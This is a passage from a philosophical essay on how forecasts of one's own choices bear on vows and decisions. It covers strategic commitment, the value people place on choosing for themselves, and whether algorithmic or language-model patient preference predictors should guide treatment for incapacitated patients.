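A third option is to let your beliefs follow the evidence but deny that a sincere vow requires believing you will keep it. Richard Holton holds that we can intend to do something without believing that we will do it. He understands a resolution as an intention meant to withstand temptations one expects to face, so expecting temptation doesn't make a resolution half-hearted. Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that a promise to do something expresses that you have resolved to do it. If both are right, you can accept the 63% and still vow sincerely, as long as your resolve is firm.

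Marušić objects that you would then have to be ready to say "I will stay with you, and there's a good chance that I won't". That sounds much like "It's raining, but I believe it isn't". "I intend to stay, but I might fail" sounds better, but he thinks this is because "I intend" there expresses something weaker than a full intention.

He also argues that such a person can't act consistently. A smoker who has decided to quit would move his dinner reservation to the nonsmoking section. If he also thinks he will probably be smoking again by the night of the dinner, he has reason to leave it alone, and he can't do both.

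Couples can often commit fully to a marriage and still prepare for its failure. They buy a house together and also sign an agreement about who gets it if they separate. The agreement is like insurance, and it needn't make either of them more likely to leave. Secretly keeping up a romance with someone else in case the marriage fails is different, because it makes failure more likely. So you can show full resolve by refusing to prepare for failure in ways that help cause it, without having to believe that you will succeed. This is a better answer than believing against the evidence or giving up outright vows, though it requires hearing "I will" at a wedding more as an expression of resolve than as a prediction.

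Your partner might still rely on the vow as a prediction of what you will do. You can prevent this by showing her the forecast. Once you have both read it, the vow can't mislead her about the odds, so any value it has must come from something other than prediction.

The other things a promise can do depend on what promises are for, and D'Cruz and Kalef mention two accounts of this. According to T. M. Scanlon, promises matter because they give people assurance about what others will do. Forecasts can also give that assurance, and a forecast that you are only 40% likely to keep a promise undermines the assurance the promise gives. According to Seana Shiffrin, a promise gives the other person a right over what you do that was previously yours. A forecast can't transfer that right, since even a 99% chance that you will stay doesn't entitle your partner to your staying.

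### Can you forecast a choice while you are making it?

The decision theorists Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi see a more basic conflict between the forecast and the decision. They deny that you can coherently assign probabilities to your own options while you are choosing between them, a view Levi sums up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out one of Spohn and Levi's arguments in order to challenge it. The argument starts from the idea that a probability is a willingness to bet at certain odds. Suppose having coffee is worth 50 cents more to you than having tea, and someone offers you a bet in which you gain $1 if you choose tea. You should take the bet and drink the tea, whether you would lose $1 or $100 by choosing coffee, because you control the outcome. Risking $100 to win $1 would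 normally show that you are almost certain of winning, but here it shows only that you prefer $1 to 50 cents, so your betting reveals no probability that you would have chosen tea. Spohn and Levi add that such a probability would be useless anyway, because you choose by comparing the options, not by predicting which one you will pick.

But the bet fails to measure the probability because it changes your choice, so its failure doesn't show that there was nothing to measure. The probability can also be useful for decisions other than the choice itself. Someone still deciding whether to take a job in another city may have to tell her landlord by Friday whether she will renew her lease. To answer sensibly, she needs some idea of how likely she is to take the job.

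Rabinowicz concludes that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) replies to a wider range of arguments, including some based on agency, and suggests several theoretical uses for probabilities about one's own choices. In Vavova's summary, Hájek finds that the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. Levi wasn't persuaded by Rabinowicz, and in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* he still maintains that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do.

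The gap between the two sides may be smaller than it looks. The decision theorist James Joyce thinks people can assign probabilities to their own options, but he holds that someone who regards herself as free need not match those probabilities to the earlier evidence about what she will do. Like Levi, he thinks she need not accept an earlier forecast of her choice while she is still deciding.

### Hearing a forecast of your own choice

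Suppose you have been thinking for months about adopting a child. A therapist who knows you well is confident that you will, and you believe her, but you still haven't decided. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses cases like this to argue that predictions and decisions answer different questions. You predict whether you will adopt by looking at the evidence, and you decide whether to adopt by weighing the reasons for and against it. However sure you are of the prediction, you still have to make the decision, and you can make it without forgetting or doubting what the therapist told you.

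Hieronymi argues that you can decide about something you regard as certain, as long as it depends on your decision. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal, and nothing you do can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide about it, so you should accept the risk and plan around it. An adoption may be certain and still depend on what you decide, so it would be a mistake to wait for it to happen as you might wait to see whether the illness develops.

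Forecasts that you will do something bad are harder to use well. Hieronymi discusses two examples from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who has learned a friend's embarrassing secret and knows that he is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre tells it straight away to impress some popular people, reasoning that he would have told someone eventually. In the other, he tells it now, in company where it will do little harm, because he expects that otherwise he would blurt it out later and do much more damage. Both decisions rely on the same forecast, but the first is objectionable because Pierre acts on the temptation he thinks he should resist. Similarly, someone who learns that her marriage has a 40% chance of lasting could use the forecast well, by turning down a job that would keep the couple apart for months, or badly, by telling herself that an affair hardly matters in a marriage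 that will probably end anyway.

Hieronymi therefore disagrees with Marušić about evidence of weakness. She thinks such evidence can both show you how difficult something will be and support a prediction that you will fail. If you have to plan around your own future decisions, something is wrong with your agency, but a good plan is usually the best response.

Announcing a forecast can also change the behavior it is about. Suppose a smoker who hears that she has a probability *q* of quitting then quits with probability 0.2 + 0.5*q*. If the predictor tells her 20%, her actual chance becomes 30%. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct after she hears it. At least one such figure always exists if her response has no sudden jumps. But if a smoker quits whenever she hears that she probably won't, and keeps smoking whenever she hears that she probably will, every announced forecast is wrong. A predictor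 might still forecast her perfectly if it didn't tell her. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even someone with full information about a free agent can't always predict what she will do, although she doesn't choose at random.

### Changing someone else's forecast

Strategic commitment works by changing what other people predict you will do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper would like to release his victim but is afraid that the victim will identify him. The victim promises to say nothing, but both can foresee that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The promise then becomes believable, because the kidnapper could reveal the secret if the victim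 talked. Schelling argues that companies similarly benefit from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody would lend them money.

A machine can sometimes provide this kind of commitment better than a person. Suppose you own the only ferry on a river and a rival is thinking of starting another. If the rival stays out, you get 3. If it enters and you yield by sharing the traffic, you get 1. If it enters and you fight by cutting fares until you both lose money, you get −1. The rival profits from entering only if you yield.

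Once the rival has entered, you will yield, because 1 is better than −1. The rival knows this in advance, so it enters and you get 1. Threatening to fight doesn't help, because the rival knows that fighting would hurt you. Suppose instead that software sets your fares and automatically starts a price war if anyone enters, and that you can't switch it off. If the rival knows this, it stays out and you get 3. The software doesn't need to forecast better than you do. It keeps the rival out because it would respond to entry with a price war, even though yielding would be better for you.

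Rivals can make mistakes, however. If a rival enters by mistake with probability *e*, for example because it never learned about the software, the rule gives you on average

3(1 − *e*) − *e* = 3 − 4*e*.

At a 10% chance of a mistake, that is 2.6, which is better than the 1 you would get by yielding only while *e* is below one half.

This limit depends heavily on how bad a fight is. If a fight costs you *L* instead of 1, the rule is worthwhile only when

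*e* < 2/(3 + *L*).

With *L* at 37, the chance of a mistake must be below 5%, and with *L* at 197 it must be below 1%. So an automatic price war may be a reasonable gamble for a ferry company, but automatic nuclear retaliation is very hard to justify unless mistakes are almost impossible.

An override is safe only if you can tell real mistakes from fake ones and the rival knows that you can. If you could cancel the price war only after a genuine mistake, you would get 3(1 − *e*) + *e*, or 3 − 2*e*, which is better than the strict rule whenever mistakes are possible. But a rival that entered on purpose could claim to have made a mistake. And if you could switch the software off whenever you liked, the rival would expect you to do so, because yielding would always pay better once the rival had entered. In the bail studies, the question was whether judges used their overrides well, but here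 an override can do harm before anyone uses it, by encouraging the rival to enter.

### What you can delegate

People also use strategic commitment to restrict their own later choices. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The gambler's casino ban works the same way, as does an app that blocks the internet until someone finishes writing a review. These arrangements are valuable as means. Ulysses wanted to hear the song and survive, and it didn't matter to him whether the ropes or his willpower kept him on the ship. If a machine can hold someone to a plan more reliably, with an acceptable risk of mistakes, that person has good reason to delegate that task to it.

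Part of a wedding vow's value is of this kind. Suppose you and your partner put your savings under the control of a program that will give everything to charity if either of you leaves, and the predictor's forecast that you will stay together rises from 40% to 90%. If you both wanted only for the marriage to last, the program would be more useful than the vow. It might also be too strong, because it would keep together some couples who ought to separate.

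Your partner probably wanted more than that. She may want you to stay because you chose her and gave her your word, and a large penalty doesn't provide that, even if it keeps you together just as long. The program also doesn't give her the right that a promise gives her on Shiffrin's account. If Chang is correct, committing yourself may also give you a reason to stay that the program couldn't create.

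A vow therefore seems to depend on the person who makes it in a way that a price war doesn't. Marriage by proxy, which some places allow, is only a partial exception. Someone else can say the words, but only with the absent person's authority, and the absent person then has to keep the promise.

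## Is choosing for yourself worth a loss of accuracy?

If choosing has value apart from its results, Maya loses something even when an app enrolls her in the program she would have chosen. That value is harder to defend when the predictor would decide better than she would. This is already true of investing, where many people who pick their own shares could expect to earn more by following an algorithm. For choosing a partner, the case is still mostly hypothetical. In 2017 Samantha Joel and colleagues tried to predict attraction between speed daters from more than 100 traits and preferences, but could not tell which two people would particularly like each other.

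### Why people want a choice

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *The Significance of Choice* (1988), gives three reasons for wanting what happens to you to depend on your own choices. One is that choosing is a means to getting what you want. A diner orders from a menu because her choice is a good guide to what she will enjoy, though it is a worse guide if she is drunk or doesn't know the cuisine. Scanlon is treating the choice as a kind of forecast, so a better forecast can replace it. If she picks her favorite dish on the menu 60% of the time and an app picks it 80% of the time, she will enjoy her meals more by letting the app order. She will also do better by letting a more accurate algorithm invest her savings, once she has told it what she is saving for and how much risk she can stand.

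Choices also express the people who make them. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, and to furnish his own living room even if a decorator would do it better. He feels this more strongly about where to work and how to live. An accurate predictor doesn't remove this value. An app that always found the present his wife would like best would give her a better present, but one that expressed less of him. He could still ask it for five suggestions and choose among them, much as he might ask her sister for ideas. But for some choices, such as which pension fund to use, few people care about expressing themselves.

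Scanlon's remaining reason is that having a choice can be a sign of a person's standing. Where adults normally choose their own careers, refusing one adult that choice implies that she is incompetent. This depends on convention, because an arranged marriage implies nothing of the kind in a place where most marriages are arranged. Greater accuracy doesn't help when someone imposes the predictor on her, and may make the insult worse, since the official reason for overruling her is that she would choose badly. But if she hands the decision over herself and can take it back, she is using her standing, not losing it. This reason therefore counts against forcing competent adults to delegate and hardly at all against letting them do so. (People who can no longer choose, such as unconscious patients, raise a separate problem.)

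### Mill on having your own plan of life

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives several arguments for letting people plan their own lives, and predictors affect them differently. Mill thought that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that fitting a man with a life is no easier than fitting him with a coat. This was a good argument against meddling neighbors in 1859, but it depends on people having better information about themselves than others have, so it weakens as predictors improve.

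He also thought that judgment, like a muscle, gets stronger only with use. If Maya delegates every large decision from the age of 20, she may be bad at making them at 40. How much that matters depends on whether she still needs the skill. Drivers who follow a navigation app probably lose some of their sense of direction, and most rarely miss it. Judgment about how to live is harder to do without, because she needs it to notice when a predictor is optimizing for the wrong goal.

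Mill's boldest claim is that a sensible person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. He thought it matters both what people do and what sort of people they are when they do it. No forecast could refute this, because it isn't a claim about results. But Mill doesn't say how much worse a life can go before living it in one's own way no longer makes up for the difference. Someone whose chosen career leaves her poor and miserable may find little comfort in having chosen it.

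### Acting on your own ideals

People who worry about living by an algorithm's advice often say that such a life would be inauthentic. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* uses one of the word's many definitions, taken from the philosopher David Brink, in which an authentic action follows the ideals that a person sincerely accepts, on reflection, when she acts. This differs from autonomy, which is about choosing freely. Someone who believes in the academic life and disapproves of corporate law would be acting autonomously but inauthentically if she freely applied to law school for the money.

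By this definition, a predictor can make people more authentic. If Maya's app accurately represents her ideals, and a large salary sways its advice less than it would sway her, following that advice may keep her truer to those ideals than deciding alone. Karlan worries that an algorithm can build in values that its users don't share and can't see. In one of his examples, a graduate student named Georgia searches for articles on whether to leave philosophy for law. She wants a representative range of views, but some law schools have secretly paid the search company to favor articles that recommend law. Even if every article she reads is accurate, she hasn't made the kind of inquiry she is committed to making.

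In a second version, nobody has paid for anything, and the search engine shows her the same articles because it predicts she will find them useful. Karlan doesn't want to condemn ordinary searching, so he asks what makes inauthentic decisions more likely. He thinks the risk is greatest when the decision is complex, the algorithm does part of the work, its workings are hidden, and the user knows little about such systems. If the algorithm does everything, as in high-speed trading, it isn't clear that the person has made a decision that could be authentic or inauthentic.

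More accuracy can't settle whether Maya should act on the ideals she has now or the ones she will have later. Many predictors would forecast how satisfied she will be later. Suppose the app correctly predicts that at 45 she would rate a life in law at 8 out of 10 and a life in philosophy at 6, because working in law would change what she cares about. Brink contrasts authenticity with prudence, which gives weight to the ideals a person will have in the future. Prudence may therefore favor law, even though she would be selling out by the ideals she holds now.

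But authenticity may not be worth much by itself. Karlan describes a hiring manager who cares only about competence and is happy for her assistant to throw out applications from people who aren't the "right kind". Her decision matches her values perfectly, yet nothing about it seems good. Karlan therefore doesn't assume that authenticity has any value beyond the value of acting rationally. A defender could answer that authenticity has value only when the person's ideals are decent, which would still cover most people's choices of career.

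### When you can't know what it will be like

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices where people can't consult their own preferences in the usual way. You can't know what a durian tastes like until you eat one, and Paul argues that becoming a parent is similar. Parenthood also changes what people want, often deeply. Someone deciding whether to have a child would ordinarily imagine life with and without one and see which she prefers. In Paul's view she can't do this, because she can't imagine life with a child well enough to value it, and her preferences may change once she has one.

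Someone deciding whether to have a child could turn to statistics about other parents, but Paul finds this disturbing. In one of Paul's examples, a woman has always expected that a child would make her happy, but she stays childless because research suggests that people like her are better off that way. Her own view of what she wants from life seems to have played no part in the decision.

Several philosophers reply that the first half of the problem is ordinary uncertainty. Richard Pettigrew proposes assigning probabilities to the possible values of parenthood and calculating its expected value. Suppose a predictor tells someone that 70% of people like her value parenthood at 10 and 30% at −5, while she values remaining childless at 4. The expected value of having a child is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so she should have one. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people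 can have good evidence about how valuable an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Paul herself accepts that people can know this about being eaten by a shark. Elizabeth Barnes points out that people can also have reasons that don't depend on what parenthood feels like, such as not wanting to become someone who puts a child ahead of everything else.

These replies are convincing about whether the choice can be rational. Paul's argument even partly supports relying on the predictor, because if nobody can imagine parenthood beforehand, a prospective parent's imagination is a poor guide and the reports of thousands of parents are probably a better one. The objection that the statistics are about other people also weakens as the predictor uses more of her own history. Patients rely on such statistics when they agree to surgery, and few feel alienated from their own lives as a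 result.

The change in preferences is harder to deal with. The parents who value parenthood at 10 are judging it by preferences that parenthood helped form. From a perfect forecast that she would be one of them, she would learn that her later self would be glad. But if she now values her independence more than anything a child could bring, the forecast wouldn't settle whether she should become that person. Paul suggests deciding instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. A forecast is still useful for that decision, since discovering parenthood is more attractive at a 70% chance of loving it than at 10%. That usefulness is a good reason to consult the predictor, but a weaker reason to let it decide.

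### What people pay to keep control

Economists have tried to measure how much people will give up to decide for themselves. This is difficult because people also keep control for other reasons, such as overrating their own ability or disliking a particular risk.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a quiz to account for both risk attitudes and overconfidence. A 2012 working paper by the same authors, with the same title, describes the procedure. Each participant previewed logic questions from her own quiz and an anonymous partner's, and estimated how likely each of them was to answer correctly. She then chose between a bet that paid $20 if she got one of her questions right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got one of his or hers right. Both bets paid $20 or nothing, so participants should have preferred the one they thought more likely to pay, whatever their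 attitude to risk. Judging each choice by the participant's own estimates also allowed for overconfidence. If she gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself cost her $1 in expected winnings.

Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, although by their own estimates this would have won them the most on average in only 56.4%. The average participant would give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves, or $0.62 to $1.19 by the working paper's estimate. But the amount varied a great deal between people. It was most often zero, and some participants preferred to depend on their partner.

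In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), the delegate was a computer algorithm. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two colored shapes. The right choice won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. The outcomes were random, so people choosing for themselves could expect to be right half the time. Before each choice, participants saw the success rate of an algorithm that could choose for them and the fee they would pay only if it was right. In a round with a £10 prize, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 offered an expected £7.20, compared with £5 from guessing.

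Participants still chose for themselves 47% to 48% of the time when the algorithm was the better deal, but delegated only about 5% of the time when it was the worse deal. Their choices cost them an average of about £0.70 in expected value, and the results were almost the same for gains and losses. Neither risk aversion nor loss aversion, measured in a separate gambling task, had a clear effect on delegation. Overconfidence, measured using participants' estimates of their own accuracy, didn't explain the result either.

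Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a more elaborate design. A participant had the right to choose a risky project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. She also stated the minimum effort another participant would have to put in for her to delegate the decision to them. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her. Later, without being told that the tasks were connected, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each of two lotteries. These had the same payoffs and odds as keeping the decision and delegating it, respectively, but involved no decision.

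Suppose keeping control gave a participant an even chance of 195 or 75 points, and delegating at her stated minimum gave her a 40% chance of 190 and a 60% chance of 100. Keeping control lowers her average payoff by only 1 point, from 136 to 135, but it is also riskier. If she values the first lottery at 120 points and the second at 130, she gives up the equivalent of 10 points to keep the decision. Both valuations reflect her attitude to risk, so it can't be mistaken for a taste for control. The lotteries also paid another participant, so her valuations included any concern for that person's earnings.

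Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, report that Swiss participants in an earlier study placed an economically meaningful value on control, and they found the same when they repeated the study in France and Japan. In one version, participants could delegate only to a simple computer program, whose effort was random. By comparing versions, they found that the only significant motive was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. Power over other people and freedom from their interference had no significant effect. *On the economic value of decision rights*, a 2023 thesis, similarly found that aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. However, another experiment that Ferreira and colleagues discuss found that people valued independence from others.

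If self-reliance is the main motive, replacing a human delegate with a machine won't remove people's reluctance to delegate. Participants also seem not to have been mainly protecting their standing, since a program that picks its effort at random implies no judgment of anyone. A modern AI system that remembered its user and explained its advice could be easier to delegate to than these programs, or it could feel more intrusive.

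### What a price for control can show

These experiments are good evidence that many people value control, but not that control is valuable. If someone enjoys making a decision, her enjoyment is a real benefit to weigh against any loss of accuracy. If she pays because she believes that living by her own choices matters, her payment is evidence of how strongly she believes it, but she could still be wrong.

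People paid to choose between two meaningless shapes, even though the choice couldn't express their character or fulfill a plan of life. The premium may therefore come partly from a general habit of keeping control, and not from anything Scanlon or Mill thought important. Conversely, people might pay far more to choose a career, where those values do apply. The 8% to 15% premium can't be reliably applied to careers, because the thesis found that the value of control varies with the size of the stakes. If it did carry over, someone expecting to earn $50,000 a year would give up $4,000 to $7,500 of it to choose her own job.

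Surveys can separate the value of freedom from the pleasure of choosing by asking about other people's choices. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options as spectators. The overwhelming majority gave freedom some value of its own. This makes it less likely that people value freedom only because they enjoy choosing, though widespread agreement doesn't prove that freedom is valuable in itself. But *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* notes that people often find choosing undesirable and give up some control in exchange for economic security.

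### When avoiding an algorithm is a mistake

People show "algorithm aversion" when they prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm that generally does better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, argue that this has several causes, only some of which are errors. People may not know how well the algorithm performs. They may forgive a doctor's mistake but abandon software after a similar one. Experts may assume that no formula could match their experience. These are errors because people want the better result but misjudge how to get it.

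Some people want to make decisions themselves. Someone may plan her own vacation because planning is part of the fun, or make her own medical decisions because she wants control over her body. Sunstein and Gaffe think choosing for themselves can make such people better off even when the results are worse. They admit that a pure desire for agency is hard to separate from a wish to take responsibility or to learn. They also expect people who find choosing stressful to prefer handing decisions over.

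Telling people how much more accurate the algorithm is helps to distinguish the two kinds of aversion. Someone who then switches to it was probably making a mistake before. Someone who believes the figures and still prefers to choose may be accepting less accuracy for the sake of agency, as many of the people choosing shapes seem to have done. Asking whether they would let a human adviser decide also helps. A patient who would gladly let a doctor choose her treatment, but refuses a more accurate algorithm, can't explain her refusal by a wish to choose for herself. She may instead distrust the algorithm or think that a person ought to make such decisions.

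People who want some control may need only a little. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people refused to use a far more accurate algorithm unless they could slightly change its results. Where small adjustments satisfy people, allowing them reduces accuracy only slightly and is better than forcing people to delegate or leaving them to choose unaided.

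When a competent adult's decision affects mainly herself, it is usually enough to tell her what she will lose by choosing for herself and let her decide whether to accept that. A retiree with $500,000 who picks his own shares and earns one percentage point less than a robo-adviser would have gives up about $5,000 in the first year. He is paying for a hobby if he knows this and enjoys picking shares, but he is making a mistake if he thinks he is beating the robo-adviser.

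## Should a predictor decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves?

An unconscious patient can't choose for herself, so the value of choosing for oneself can't count against letting a predictor decide for her. Someone else, usually a relative, will decide anyway. Suppose Rosa, who is 79 and has moderate dementia, develops pneumonia and will die without a ventilator. With one, she may go home, probably more confused than before, or she may spend her last weeks attached to a machine. Her doctors don't think using the ventilator is clearly better or worse than withholding it, so they ask her daughter Elena to decide.

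The usual standard for Elena's decision is substituted judgment, which means deciding as the incapacitated patient would have decided, regardless of Elena's own wishes. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the standard as a way of respecting the autonomy that patients had before they lost capacity. The standard also makes this an unusually clear case for delegation, because the stated aim is to be right about what Rosa would have wanted, and a predictor may be right more often than a loving daughter.

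### How often relatives are right

To test how well relatives predict a patient's wishes, researchers ask a competent person whether she would want treatment in a hypothetical situation, such as a coma with a small chance of recovery, and then ask her relative to predict her answer. In a 2006 review of such studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates (the people who decide for incapacitated patients) were right about 68% of the time. Ahmad (2025), citing the review in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, writes that accuracy rarely exceeds this level, even among close relatives.

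Relatives' 68% accuracy is not impressive on a yes-or-no question, since random guessing would be right half the time. Relatives also suffer from having to guess. Stacey Kusterbeck, reporting for a medical trade publisher, describes surrogates who feel responsible for the patient's death if they stop treatment and feel bad about the patient's suffering if they continue it.

No test can show how often relatives are right at the bedside. A patient who dies can't confirm the decision, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Elena may do better than the 68% because she knows the actual prognosis and has seen her mother every week, or worse because she is exhausted and afraid. But researchers can still compare relatives and a predictor fairly by giving both the same imaginary cases.

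### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, sex and religion. A model would learn which facts go with which answers. Given the same kinds of facts about Rosa, it would estimate the chance that she would have accepted a ventilator.

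Earp and a group that includes Rid and Wendler have since proposed a personalized version. They would take a language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and perhaps social media posts. Doctors or relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the decision at hand. The group was still working on a prototype when it published its 2026 paper. (One of its members owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.)

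Neither kind is in use. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital has successfully adopted any such algorithm, though they have been proposed for nearly two decades. It attributes this more to their design than to ethical problems. Developers have tried to imitate an advance directive, a document in which people state their wishes beforehand, by predicting a few general preferences. But doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with decisions that depend on the setting and change over time.

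### What the tests have found

The best test so far, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) by Georg Starke and colleagues, used a conventional statistical approach and data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. The researchers trained three models to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third added more detailed information about personal preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

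All three models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is the stronger result because it concerns the same people and the same question. The 68% in the older review is only slightly lower, and it comes from different people answering different questions. Ralf Jox and Starke had earlier criticized the personalized predictor, so they were unlikely to be biased in its favor.

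Tests of language models are weaker evidence. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. It was right only 53% of the time with five sample answers and 64% with ten, after which more examples barely helped. In an earlier study by the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir used 50 synthetic patients generated from real choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that the roughly 70% figure applies to average choices where patients' preferences are similar, and that it remains unclear whether language models can predict how individuals differ.

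*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure from a very small study. Fifteen people in Singapore trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios. The agent and its user agreed 86.7% of the time, or in about 65 of 75 decisions. But each round began with users setting out their preferences, which an unconscious patient can't do. The study shows that an agent can apply wishes someone has just described, but it provides much less evidence about whether an agent can infer wishes nobody recorded.

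### Why a high score may show little about the person

Suppose 80 of 100 patients would want resuscitation. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone would usually be right, like the forecast that every defendant will return to court. Its accuracy would be 80%, compared with 68% for relatives, but it could never protect anyone from unwanted treatment.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, checked whether language models that imitate particular people do better than this. In one of their datasets, about 2,000 Americans had answered some survey questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. People's first answers predicted their second with an accuracy of 81.6 out of 100. A language model given a detailed description of each person scored 72.7, or 89.0% of that. Using the average of other people's answers as the prediction for each person scored 75.6, or 92.6%. The average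 was also more accurate than the language model in the other three datasets.

Ahn and colleagues then removed the average from each answer to see how well the model predicted people's differences from it. About 61% of that variation was stable between the two occasions, so a predictor could in principle capture it. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The model captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%.

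Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built language-model agents from the transcripts. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers about 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. This figure is a ratio, so if people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, an agent that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time. In support of a personalized predictor, Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical preferences would be much better than most relatives manage. That is true, but Park's result doesn't show that the agents are that accurate. Without a comparison with guessing the average answer, we also can't tell how much even a high ratio reflects knowledge of the individual.

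Fine-tuned models captured less of the question-specific differences than the original models in both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare them. But the fine-tuned models had learned from many people's survey answers, not one person's letters and conversations, and the questions weren't about treatment. The language model did much better on questions about support for policies than on the others, perhaps because the descriptions of people contained more information relevant to those questions. A two-hour interview about illness and dying might therefore help more than a general one.

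Language models may also make poor use of the information they have. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney, but the examples barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also decline to choose. If Rosa had answered 20 questions about treatment, a simple model fitted to her answers might predict her choices better than a digital twin.

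A predictor that knows only what the average patient wants can still be more accurate than relatives, and the average may be the best guess available when nobody knows anything about a patient. But accuracy doesn't settle whether to use the predictor. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want resuscitation, and a program predicts that all of them do. It is right about 80 patients. Relatives correctly identify 58 of the 80 who want resuscitation and ten of the 20 who don't, so they are right about 68. Following the program would give 20 people resuscitation they would have refused. Following the relatives would give it to only ten such people, but deny it to 22 who wanted it. Following the relatives does less harm if an unwanted resuscitation is more than 2.2 times as bad as a wrongly withheld one.

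Ahmad thinks wrongly withholding resuscitation is the worse error because it is irreversible, while doctors and families can still reconsider treatment that has begun. A patient who fears surviving with severe brain damage more than dying might disagree. If the aim is to decide as the patient would have, her own view of which error is worse should count, and the predictor would have to predict that too.

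### Group data and autonomy

Critics of the population-based predictor argue that it fails to respect patients' autonomy even when it is right. Rosa may be an elderly Catholic who thinks her faith, but not her age, is a reason to accept or refuse a ventilator. The predictor would use both. Its defenders can answer that it treats her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. Elena might similarly take the fact that most of her mother's friends refused as evidence that her mother would too.

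The personalized version relies on Rosa's own words, which seems more respectful. Starke and Jox object that respecting her autonomy requires understanding her reasons, through the kind of shared history that relatives have. Earp and colleagues reply that we can know what someone wants without knowing why. If a grandfather has said he doesn't want treatment if he is in a coma and has less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that even if they don't understand his reasons. They add that relatives' low accuracy suggests shared history often doesn't give relatives this understanding.

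Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma for the personalized predictor in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If Rosa's emails contain relevant statements about treatment, people can read them without a model imitating her. If the emails contain none, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population while still sounding like Rosa. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would show relatives her statements with their dates and contexts. Elena could then see that a remark about "pulling the plug" was a joke, which a fine-tuned model might not detect.

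The dilemma is too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. Rosa may never have mentioned ventilators, but she may have complained often about depending on others, turned down an operation and admired a friend who stopped chemotherapy. None of these facts is conclusive, but together they might make refusal likely. Meehl found that people are worse than formulas at combining many weak clues, and Marchegiani's tool would leave that job to Elena. But Marchegiani's point about misleading fluency remains strong. A predictor that gives a confident answer in Rosa's voice with almost no evidence would be worse than one that openly reports a population average.

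More generally, the autonomy objection is a weak argument for relying on relatives, because Elena's guess is no more Rosa's own decision than a prediction is. If only Rosa's own decision would fully respect her autonomy, nobody can fully respect it now. Some critics would then decide in her best interests, but Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors could improve those decisions too, even if using impersonal data for substituted judgment is wrong.

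### Whose data, and whose values

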